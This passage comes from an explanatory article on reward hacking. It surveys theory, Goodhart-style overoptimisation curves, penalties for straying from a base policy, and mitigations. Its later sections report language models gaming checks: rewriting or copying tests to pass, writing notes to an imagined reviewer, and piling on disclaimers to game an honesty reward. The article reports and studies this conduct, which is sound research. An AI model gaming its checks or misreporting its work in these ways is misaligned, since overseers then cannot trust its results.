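| Clean up, then rest | 9.5 | 9 |
| Clean up, then spill, repeatedly | 7.37 | 4.74 |
| Hesitate, then rest | 6.33 | 6 |
| Leave the dirt | 0 | 0 |

If training takes the robot from hesitating to spilling, the proxy value rises from 6.33 to 7.37 and the true value falls from 6 to 4.74. More training might eventually take it to resting, which is best under both rewards. A smaller bonus would not remove the problem, because for any bonus above zero there is some degree of hesitation from which a change to spilling raises the proxy value and lowers the true value.

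Skalse and colleagues show that the problem remains even if we ignore bad policies, which a good learning algorithm shouldn't end up with. The policies within any positive margin of the best proxy value include an open set, and so do the nearly deterministic policies, so the theorem still applies. It assumes finitely many states and actions and a Markov reward, but makes no assumptions about the transitions.

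A proxy can still differ from the true reward without changing the ranking of policies, for example through a change of scale or a potential-based bonus. But a reward for one narrow task will not normally be equivalent to a reward that reflects everything people care about. Skalse and colleagues therefore expect almost all learned rewards to be hackable. They suggest using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

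### Finite sets of policies

The result is more encouraging when the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones. Every reward then has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. To find one, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the original reward into its own negative, so the ranking of the policies must change at some point. Because the policies' values change continuously, two policies must tie before their order can reverse, and stopping at the first tie gives an unhackable partner.

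The clean-up bonus follows such a path, and the first tie, between resting and spilling, occurs when the bonus is 1. If the only options are resting, spilling and leaving the dirt, the reward at that point is a simplification of B.

The original theorem required only that at least two policies in the list have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. If they do, any change to the reward that gives two different points on the line equal value gives all of them equal value, and the reward becomes trivial. The simplest counterexample is a list with only two policies, say resting and spilling. A non-trivial reward must rank one above the other, so any two such rewards rank them either the same way or in opposite ways. The correction is minor, since most lists of policies meet the extra condition.

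The finite case covers a Q-learning agent with a fixed exploration rate, which moves among finitely many policies, but it doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust probabilities continuously. Language models trained with these methods sample their words at random. Even when a proxy is unhackable, the true value can still fall. With a bonus of 1, resting and spilling both have a proxy value of 10, so the robot could drift from one to the other and lose 4.26 of true value.

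### Errors in the agent's model of the environment

A similar problem can arise with a correct reward if the agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Many agents predict the results of their actions using a world model, a learned approximation of the transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two sets of transition probabilities exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy is better than another with the first set but worse with the second. When the world model and the real environment differ in this way, an agent that improves its plan according to the model may do worse in reality.

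The paper proves a closely parallel theorem for transition probabilities. On any collection of policies that includes an open set, two sets of transition probabilities are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. As with rewards, considering only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't rule out exploitability.

Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over, because changing the transitions changes the visit counts themselves, and the value then changes non-linearly. The new proof instead compares how small adjustments to a policy's action probabilities change its value under the world model and in reality. If the two directions of steepest increase differ, some small adjustment raises one value and lowers the other, which gives a reversal. If the directions agree throughout an open set of policies, they agree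 everywhere, because value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and any equation between such functions that holds on an open set holds everywhere. The two rankings are then identical. This argument also covers a change of reward, so it gives a second proof of Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

For finite lists of policies, the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable reward don't guarantee a useful unexploitable model. The paper's counterexample has three policies. One earns 1 on every step whatever the transitions are, another always earns 0, and the third always comes out in between. Every world model therefore ranks them the same way, which rules out an unexploitable model with a different ranking. The missing guarantee is less alarming than it sounds here, because no error in the model could mislead the agent.

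The paper also bounds how large a reversal can be, given the model's largest error in any transition. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the world model misplaces at most 1% of the probability after any action. At γ = 0.9, where returns can be at most 10, the bound implies that if the model ranks one policy above another by more than about 0.83, the second policy cannot actually be better by more than that amount. At γ = 0.99, where returns can reach 100, the figure is about 50. The bound therefore permits reversals of about 8% of the maximum return when planning over roughly ten steps, and about half of it over roughly a hundred. This is the worst case, and typical reversals may be much smaller.

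### When omitted features compete for resources

The theorems so far show that a reversal exists, but not that optimisation will lead to it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimisation must lead to one. In the paper's model, people's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The proxy includes some of the attributes but omits at least one, and the robot raises the proxy as far as it can.

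If such a robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could take resources from an omitted attribute and use them for one that the proxy includes. That minimum might be tolerable. For true utility to fall without limit, moving far enough in any direction must also make the world impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

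Suppose a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, x, and its users' well-being, y, with 0 as the normal level of each. Screen space is limited, so x + y can be at most 0. The true utility is 100 − 2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, so each extra point of either attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The proxy is revenue alone, and the system starts with low revenue and high well-being.

| Revenue (x) | Well-being (y) | True utility |
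|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4 | 83.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 98 |
| 4 | −4 | 83.9 |
| 7 | −7 | −28 |
| 10 | −10 | −924 |

At first, raising revenue helps, because revenue is scarce and users can spare some well-being. Beyond the second row, each point of revenue lowers utility because the loss of well-being outweighs the gain. If well-being could not fall below −4, utility would end up no lower than it started. The result also depends on the shape of the utility function. If utility were 2x + y, the gain from a point of revenue would always outweigh the loss of well-being, so maximising revenue alone would keep raising utility indefinitely.

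Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example has four attributes (revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being). Utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. An equal division gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no attribute can be negative, maximising revenue plus engagement gives about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The researchers find that when the system starts with high diversity and well-being, utility first rises and then falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

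They also examine two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing any omitted attribute, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example with two attributes, this would hold well-being at 4 and leave revenue at −4, which is safe but achieves nothing. The other is to keep updating the proxy so that it includes whatever currently matters most. The designer would reward revenue until both attributes reached 0 and then stop, for a utility of 98. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up and doesn't waste the resources it takes from omitted attributes. If the robot might waste those resources, the only guarantee against loss is to switch it off at once.

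The model is limited because it considers only proxies that ignore some attribute entirely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection from Neth, who suggests also studying proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than the true utility. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such a proxy can also be catastrophic, meaning that optimising it without limit drives true value to its minimum.

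Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that give the correct value to most states of the world. They prove that a wrong value for one state can be enough for catastrophe if people regard no state as perfect. In their railway example, two trains approach a junction, where each can go straight on or turn. People value the four outcomes at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, if both trains turn and crash, 0. A proxy that is right about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 makes the crash optimal. The error must fall on the worst outcome and be large enough to rank it above all the others, so the proof doesn't show that a typical error would be catastrophic.

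### From possible reversals to actual harm

A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if the difference in value is tiny or no learning algorithm would ever find those policies. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and describe their definition as arguably too strict. A policy with a low proxy value and a high true value also counts against a proxy just as much as the reverse, although an agent is unlikely to come across a complex policy of this kind by accident. In their example, an agent that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small differences, or weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

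Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training actually passes through a reversal in one simple setting. An automatic check accepts all of a language model's correct answers and some wrong ones, and the reward is 1 for each accepted answer. Let p be the share of answers that the check accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, p never falls, but q can move either way. A reversal happens if and only if, at some moment,

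p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the loss from accepted answers becoming less reliable, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted. Suppose p rises from 50% to 60%. If q rises from 10% to 20% at the same time, the share of correct answers still rises, from 45% to 48%. If q rises to 30% instead, the share falls to 42%. The check is equally hackable in both cases, but the results differ because the model's behaviour changes differently during training.

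Even when improving a proxy lowers the true reward, people may be no worse off than before the agent existed. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find unhackability too restrictive and count a proxy as hacked only if optimising it produces a lower true value than the base policy had. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the base policy may itself be very good, so doing worse than it isn't always harmful. They also object that comparing a result with a single reference point can't show how bad it is.

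Marklund and colleagues instead use two reference points: the true value if nobody deploys the agent, and the true value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In their grid example, the first is about 7.8, because people have already brought the world close to its best state and keep improving it, and the second is 0. If training took an agent from 9 to 8.5, that would be a reversal, but the agent would still do some good. At 7 it would do harm by undoing about a tenth of the difference between the two reference points, and at 0 it would undo all of it.

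## What happens as a proxy reward is optimised harder

A hackable proxy may do no harm during training. However, when researchers track the proxy and true values, they often find that the true value rises with the proxy for a while, peaks, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

Researchers usually link this pattern to Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control. The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues give the example of exams. Students who understand a subject tend to get higher marks, so a student who wants a better mark will usually study. Under enough pressure the student may also cheat, which raises the mark without improving understanding. Taken literally,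 the law implies only that the mark stops being informative, which is a weaker claim than that the true value rises and then falls.

### Where the path turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically. Each reward has a direction in the polytope of achievable visit counts along which its value rises fastest. Training on the proxy roughly follows the proxy's direction until it reaches a face of the polytope, where it has to turn.

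The cleaning robot example is small enough to show this exactly. Suppose the true reward is B, which rewards time in a clean room, and the proxy is B plus a bonus of 2 for each clean-up. Training starts with a robot that chooses every action by coin toss. Its visit counts lie inside the triangle whose corners are the visit counts for resting, repeated spilling and leaving the dirt.

| Point on the path | Proxy value | True value |
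|---|---|---|
| Start: every action by coin toss | 10 | 4.5 |
| Edge: the robot no longer leaves any dirt | 14.17 | 5.83 |
| Corner: clean up, then spill, repeatedly | 15.26 | 4.74 |

At first, the visit counts move in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. The true value rises too, because this direction is about 53° from the one that raises the true value fastest, and any angle below 90° gives an increase. The robot leaves less and less dirt until that count reaches zero, which is an edge of the triangle. From there the path can only follow the edge, towards resting or towards spilling. It turns towards spilling, which has the higher proxy value, and the true value falls.

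In a larger environment, the path may meet many faces. The true value can keep rising after a turn, and it is less likely to fall if the angle between the two rewards is small. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy gain per unit of movement shrinks with each turn. So late in training, the visit counts move in a direction closer to perpendicular to the proxy's, and even a small disagreement between the rewards can then make the true value fall. Real learning algorithms follow this path only approximately.

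### How often the true value falls, and what stopping early costs

To estimate how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 data points from grid worlds, walks along a cliff edge, branching trees and randomly generated environments. In each environment they drew two rewards at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy progressively harder, for example by shrinking a bonus for acting randomly. Performance on the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The fall was smaller for short-sighted agents, meaning those with a low discount factor.

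That percentage depends on the mix of environments and rewards in the experiment. Designers don't choose proxies at random, so their proxies could be safer or more dangerous than the ones tested.

If the true value is going to fall, the obvious remedy is to stop training before it does. The difficulty is that the designer can't see the true value. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires only an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when

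(gain in proxy value) / (distance moved in visit counts) < sin θ × (length of the proxy vector)

The length excludes the part of the proxy that adds the same amount to every policy's value. Below this threshold, the next step would lower the policy's value under at least one possible true reward within the angle θ of the proxy.

For the robot with a bonus of 2, the threshold is about 1.0. The proxy value rises by 1.25 per unit of distance along the first stretch but by only 0.39 along the edge, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true value peaks. With a bonus of 0.5, the angle is about 20° and the threshold is 0.25, and the same rule stops training too early. The edge now leads towards resting, which is best under both rewards, but the proxy value rises by only 0.19 per unit along it. Training stops at a true value of 6.57, although continuing would have raised it to 9.

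In the experiments the rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Its guarantee also fails if the designer sets θ too low, and visit counts are hard to estimate in large environments. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

### Giving more capable agents the same faulty reward

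Optimisation pressure also rises when developers use a larger network, train for longer or give the agent better sensors. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied these factors in four simulated environments while keeping the faulty reward fixed. The agent's task was to drive a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, tighten or relax social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, or fly a plane along a river in the Atari game Riverraid.

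"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" sorts its nine proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity that seems to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of average journey time. A proxy with an error of scope measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on motorways and pushes congestion onto side streets.

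| Environment | Kind of error | Proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Speed in place of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
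| COVID | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for illness | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Ontological | Survival with little shooting, in place of points | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes | No |

The largest networks had a hundred to ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine settings the larger networks got less true reward, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly at some size. When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks let an autonomous car join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks left the car and its passengers stopped on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway moved faster and the average speed rose.

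Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control of acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. Longer training on the misweighted Riverraid proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. But capability could also help. Agents rewarded for staying alive while shooting little became better at dodging, passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

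The abrupt changes are the most worrying result, because tests on smaller networks would give little warning of them. Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward would not have helped much, because the correlation was usually high in the trained agents even where reward hacking had occurred. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect harmful policies by comparing their action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

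These were small networks that learned from scratch, and the experiments are now almost five years old. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a comparable change within single training runs of two language models. The models earned reward when their code passed a set of tests, which they could also rewrite. For about ten steps they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then wrote genuine solutions for about fifteen steps, after which they tried the tests again and rewrote them successfully. The same sequence appeared in all five repetitions for both models. Someone who checked only at step 20 could have concluded that the models had stopped trying to rewrite the tests for good.

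### Fitted curves for reward models

For language models, the classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring true quality would have taken an enormous number of human judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

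They optimised the proxy reward either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the base policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed. It is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand samples and about 10 for sixty thousand.

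Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The gold score starts at 0. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks as d grows. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would come at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples. The reinforcement learning curve has its own fitted coefficients and peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to a thousand samples, and it correctly predicted the results up to sixty thousand.

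Larger proxy models had a smaller β for best-of-n, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger networks often did more harm, although Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes.

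Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Longer answers may have been better throughout that data, for instance, so the reward model keeps scoring them higher well past the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy doesn't explain the fall. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance, choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the true score, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

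The gold model's scores count as correct by definition in this experiment, so it leaves out another source of error. In real training, people's ratings can differ from what they want.

### What recent work has confirmed and changed

The rise and fall still occurs in current language models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. A language model supplied the reward by grading answers against a list of criteria, and a stronger model from another developer checked them every twenty steps. On the medical test, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would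 shift all of that judge's scores equally. When the researchers dropped a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, the fall on the science test shrank to 18.0 or 16.4 points, respectively.

A fall in the true value can also be hard to see from the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent trained to answer questions by searching. The agent could earn points for searching a lot, citing sources and following the format, whether or not its answer was right. The reward was about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

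*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among a model's answers. As these methods optimise a proxy harder, the true value can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the gain over the base policy is at most

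σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of answer quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. With K = 2, the gain cannot exceed 2σ, however much data is available. With few comparisons, a larger K stops helping and may do harm. The recommended K is therefore roughly log(pM).

The experiments on the effect of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If this held indefinitely, doubling the gain would mean raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or the square root of M, but the exact formula is less certain because plain log M fits the smallest proxies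 almost as well. The experiments used a model's preferences in place of people's, and they reweighted or selected sampled answers without training a policy.

KL divergence has turned out to be an unreliable sign of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues had already found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while its logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. If that log averages over tokens, as is common, the figure for a whole answer would be much larger, but the low logged value could still mislead anyone monitoring it. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports similar KL values across three model sizes, with severe over-optimisation at 2.8 billion parameters but no immediate collapse at 1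 billion or 6.9 billion.

The same paper found that a well-tuned penalty on KL divergence kept training stable where a bonus for randomness did not. This is more encouraging than the result from Gao and colleagues, who found that the penalty acted only like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. They warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

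Another possible remedy is to collect new human judgements during training and use them to retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final score. Going from one round to two would therefore raise the score as much as going from two to four. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining. It also reports the decline in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

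### A guarantee for policies that stay close to a base policy

Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated. Starting from this observation, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it matches what they want in the behaviour they are used to seeing. They formalise this as a correlation r above 0 between the proxy and the true reward across the states and actions that a base policy visits. In the traffic simulation, the base policy imitates human drivers, whose higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. The correlation breaks down when a car waits on the slip road indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

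Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing the result with the base policy rather than with the peak. The cleaning robot with a bonus of 2 ended at 4.74, below its peak of 5.83 but above its starting value of 4.5. If the coin-tossing robot were the base policy, this would not be reward hacking by their definition.

Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in true value:

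(J(π) − J(base)) / σ ≥ (1/r) [ (J̃(π) − J̃(base)) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

The left side is the new policy's gain in true value over the base policy. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy, puts the gain on a common scale. The first term in the square brackets is the corresponding gain in proxy value, which the designer can measure. The second term is a penalty for changing the visit counts. It disappears if r = 1 and grows as the correlation weakens. The bound as a whole rises with r, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ².

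The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the visit counts have moved. After scaling each policy's visit counts so that they add up to 1, it is

χ² = Σₛ,ₐ μ(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1

where μ and μ_base are the scaled counts. Because the base policy's count is in the denominator, visiting places the base policy rarely goes is very costly. Suppose the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends 20%. Then χ² is about 3.6 and the KL divergence is about 0.43. If the base policy spent only 0.01% of its time there, χ² would be about 400, but the KL divergence only about 1.3. The theorem doesn't apply at all if the new policy goes somewhere the base policy never goes.

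Suppose r = 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.64, the penalty is 0.48, and the true value must have risen by at least (0.6 − 0.48)/0.8 = 0.15 standard deviations. If χ² is 1.44, the bound is −0.15, so the true value may have fallen. The theorem is a reason to maximise the proxy value minus σ̃√(1 − r²) × √χ². An improvement may not exist, but if the bound is positive, the policy has improved.

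Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties of this kind in several of Pan and colleagues' environments and on a language model. In the glucose simulation they swapped the two rewards, making the patient's health the true reward and the cost of treatment the proxy. The table gives median true rewards, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Language model |
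|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on visit counts | −1.25 | −48.9 | Same as for actions |
| χ² penalty on visit counts | −1.15 | −47.6 | Same as for actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | Not tested |

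Without a penalty, the results were far worse than those of the base policy in all three cases. The penalties prevented most of the damage, and the penalties on visit counts did best in the traffic and glucose tasks. For the language model, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The "true" reward there was itself a larger reward model, and the researchers didn't train on it because they found it could be hacked too.

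The figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because each penalty has the strength that gave the best true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that a designer who can't see the true reward can't choose the strength this way. They instead train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. Their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, as expected, since it optimises for the worst case. It also needs a value for r, and they know of no principled way to choose one.

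### Why small changes in action probabilities can add up

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities, which are easy to calculate. Over a long run, however, a small change at each step can lead to very different situations.

Suppose a machine following a base policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a fault state that it never leaves, and a new policy raises this to 1%. At γ = 0.99, the base policy spends about 9% of its discounted time in the fault state and the new policy about 50%. The average KL divergence between their action probabilities is only about 0.007, because each decision changes very little and, once the machine has failed, the two policies act identically and incur no further penalty. The χ² divergence between their visit counts is about 2, because it includes all the time spent in the fault state.

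In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin every five minutes was also a small change in action probabilities, but over time it moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound on the true value. This may also explain why Pan and colleagues' detectors, which compared action probabilities, were unreliable.

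For a language model that writes a single reply, penalising action probabilities is the same as penalising visit counts, because the whole reply can count as one action. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

Visit counts are much harder to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated them with an additional network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Liu and colleagues found that this network had too little training, so the agent could still enter situations that the base policy rarely or never visited. Training the network for longer made the same penalty work better in the worst case.

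### What staying close gives up

A penalty for departing from a base policy's usual behaviour also discourages good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows. The loss was modest in the traffic and glucose simulations, where the best penalised policies achieved about 84% and 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic simulation, the best penalised policy achieved only about 21%, although part of that gap arose because the proxy left out political costs.

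Two methods from 2026 try to restrict training more selectively. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction in which the model's parameters can change. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the few directions that account for most of the resulting change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies in these "trusted" directions.

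The experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters and mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary training, the true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to 0.00 after two passes through the data. Two existing methods for stabilising training also ended at 0.00, while the trusted-direction runs ended between 0.510 and 0.529. These final scores are only slightly above the peak of ordinary training, so the main benefit is that the designer doesn't have to know when to stop, which is valuable when the true reward is hidden. Keeping more directions gave the model more freedom to learn but weakened the protection. The method also needs clean data, which the two existing methods didn't use, and this preliminary study covered only one model and one kind of loophole.

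Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply pessimism to best-of-n selection. They argue that keeping the whole distribution of answers close to the base policy is too conservative, because it penalises unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their method instead gives each answer its own penalty. They train a small network on the language model's typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unlike the typical ones, so they subtract a multiple of the error from its reward.

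This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 71.5% to 81.1% with 512 samples per question. The reward model alone had peaked at 79.3% with fewer samples, so here the method did better than the reward model could with the best number of samples. Part of the gain may come from favouring answers in the required format. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of a thousand was wrong and incorrectly formatted, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

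Reward optimisation worked less well on harder questions. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model alone scored 1.7% with 512 samples, and the combined method scored 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar answer scored 22.1%, so using the reward model made the results worse.

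## Reward hacking in language models

For programming and mathematics tasks, developers mostly reward language models using automatic checks instead of a reward model. A language model can pass such a check in ways the check's author never intended.

In each round of training on automatically checked tasks, the model receives a task, such as a programming problem, and writes an attempt, which may include pages of reasoning and dozens of commands. A program scores the attempt, typically giving it 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. Developers commonly collect several attempts at the same task and use their average reward as the baseline in a policy-gradient update, so attempts that score above the average become more likely.

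### A function that passes its tests

Suppose a language model is asked to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and the tests try it on 2, 7, 9 and 15. The model makes eight attempts. Two of them work for any number, and five fail a test because of a bug. The remaining one answers "prime" for 2 and 7 and "not prime" for everything else. It passes all four tests but is wrong about 11.

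| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 2 | 1 | +0.625 |
| Function with a bug | 5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Answers copied from the tests | 1 | 1 | +0.625 |

The update gives the copied answers the same weight as each correct function. It also applies to every token of the attempt, so if the model reasoned beforehand that only four numbers mattered, that reasoning becomes more likely too. If training raised the probability of all the passing attempts by the same factor until no attempts failed, the model would write a correct function in two-thirds of its attempts, up from a quarter, and cheat by copying the answers in a third, up from an eighth.

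On a harder problem, the seven honest attempts might all fail. The average reward is then 0.125, so the attempt that copied the answers scores 0.875 above average and the others score 0.125 below. The update reinforces copying more strongly than before and makes every honest attempt less likely, even one that was nearly right. If a task has no honest solution, the update can reinforce only a shortcut. A correct function solves only one problem, but copying works on any problem whose expected answers are visible, so training on thousands of tasks can reinforce the same shortcut thousands of times.

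*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests for this behaviour using existing programming problems. The agents could write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. To detect this, the researchers ran hidden tests, checked whether the test files had changed, and asked a language model to judge each attempt. In the prime number example, a hidden test on 11 would expose the copied answers, but a genuine attempt with a bug might fail it too. The language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

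### Loopholes in ordinary training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two cases from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently learned this from tasks whose prompts did mention one. It also piled on disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks, and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

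Two months later Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. Each environment consists of a task, its tools and its check. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration, so the share that could be hacked may have been well below 10%, although the review could also have missed some. The company had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

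A reward that looks harmless can also produce unwanted behaviour. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. OpenAI had trained a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model gave higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on some of the resulting text, which reinforced the habit.

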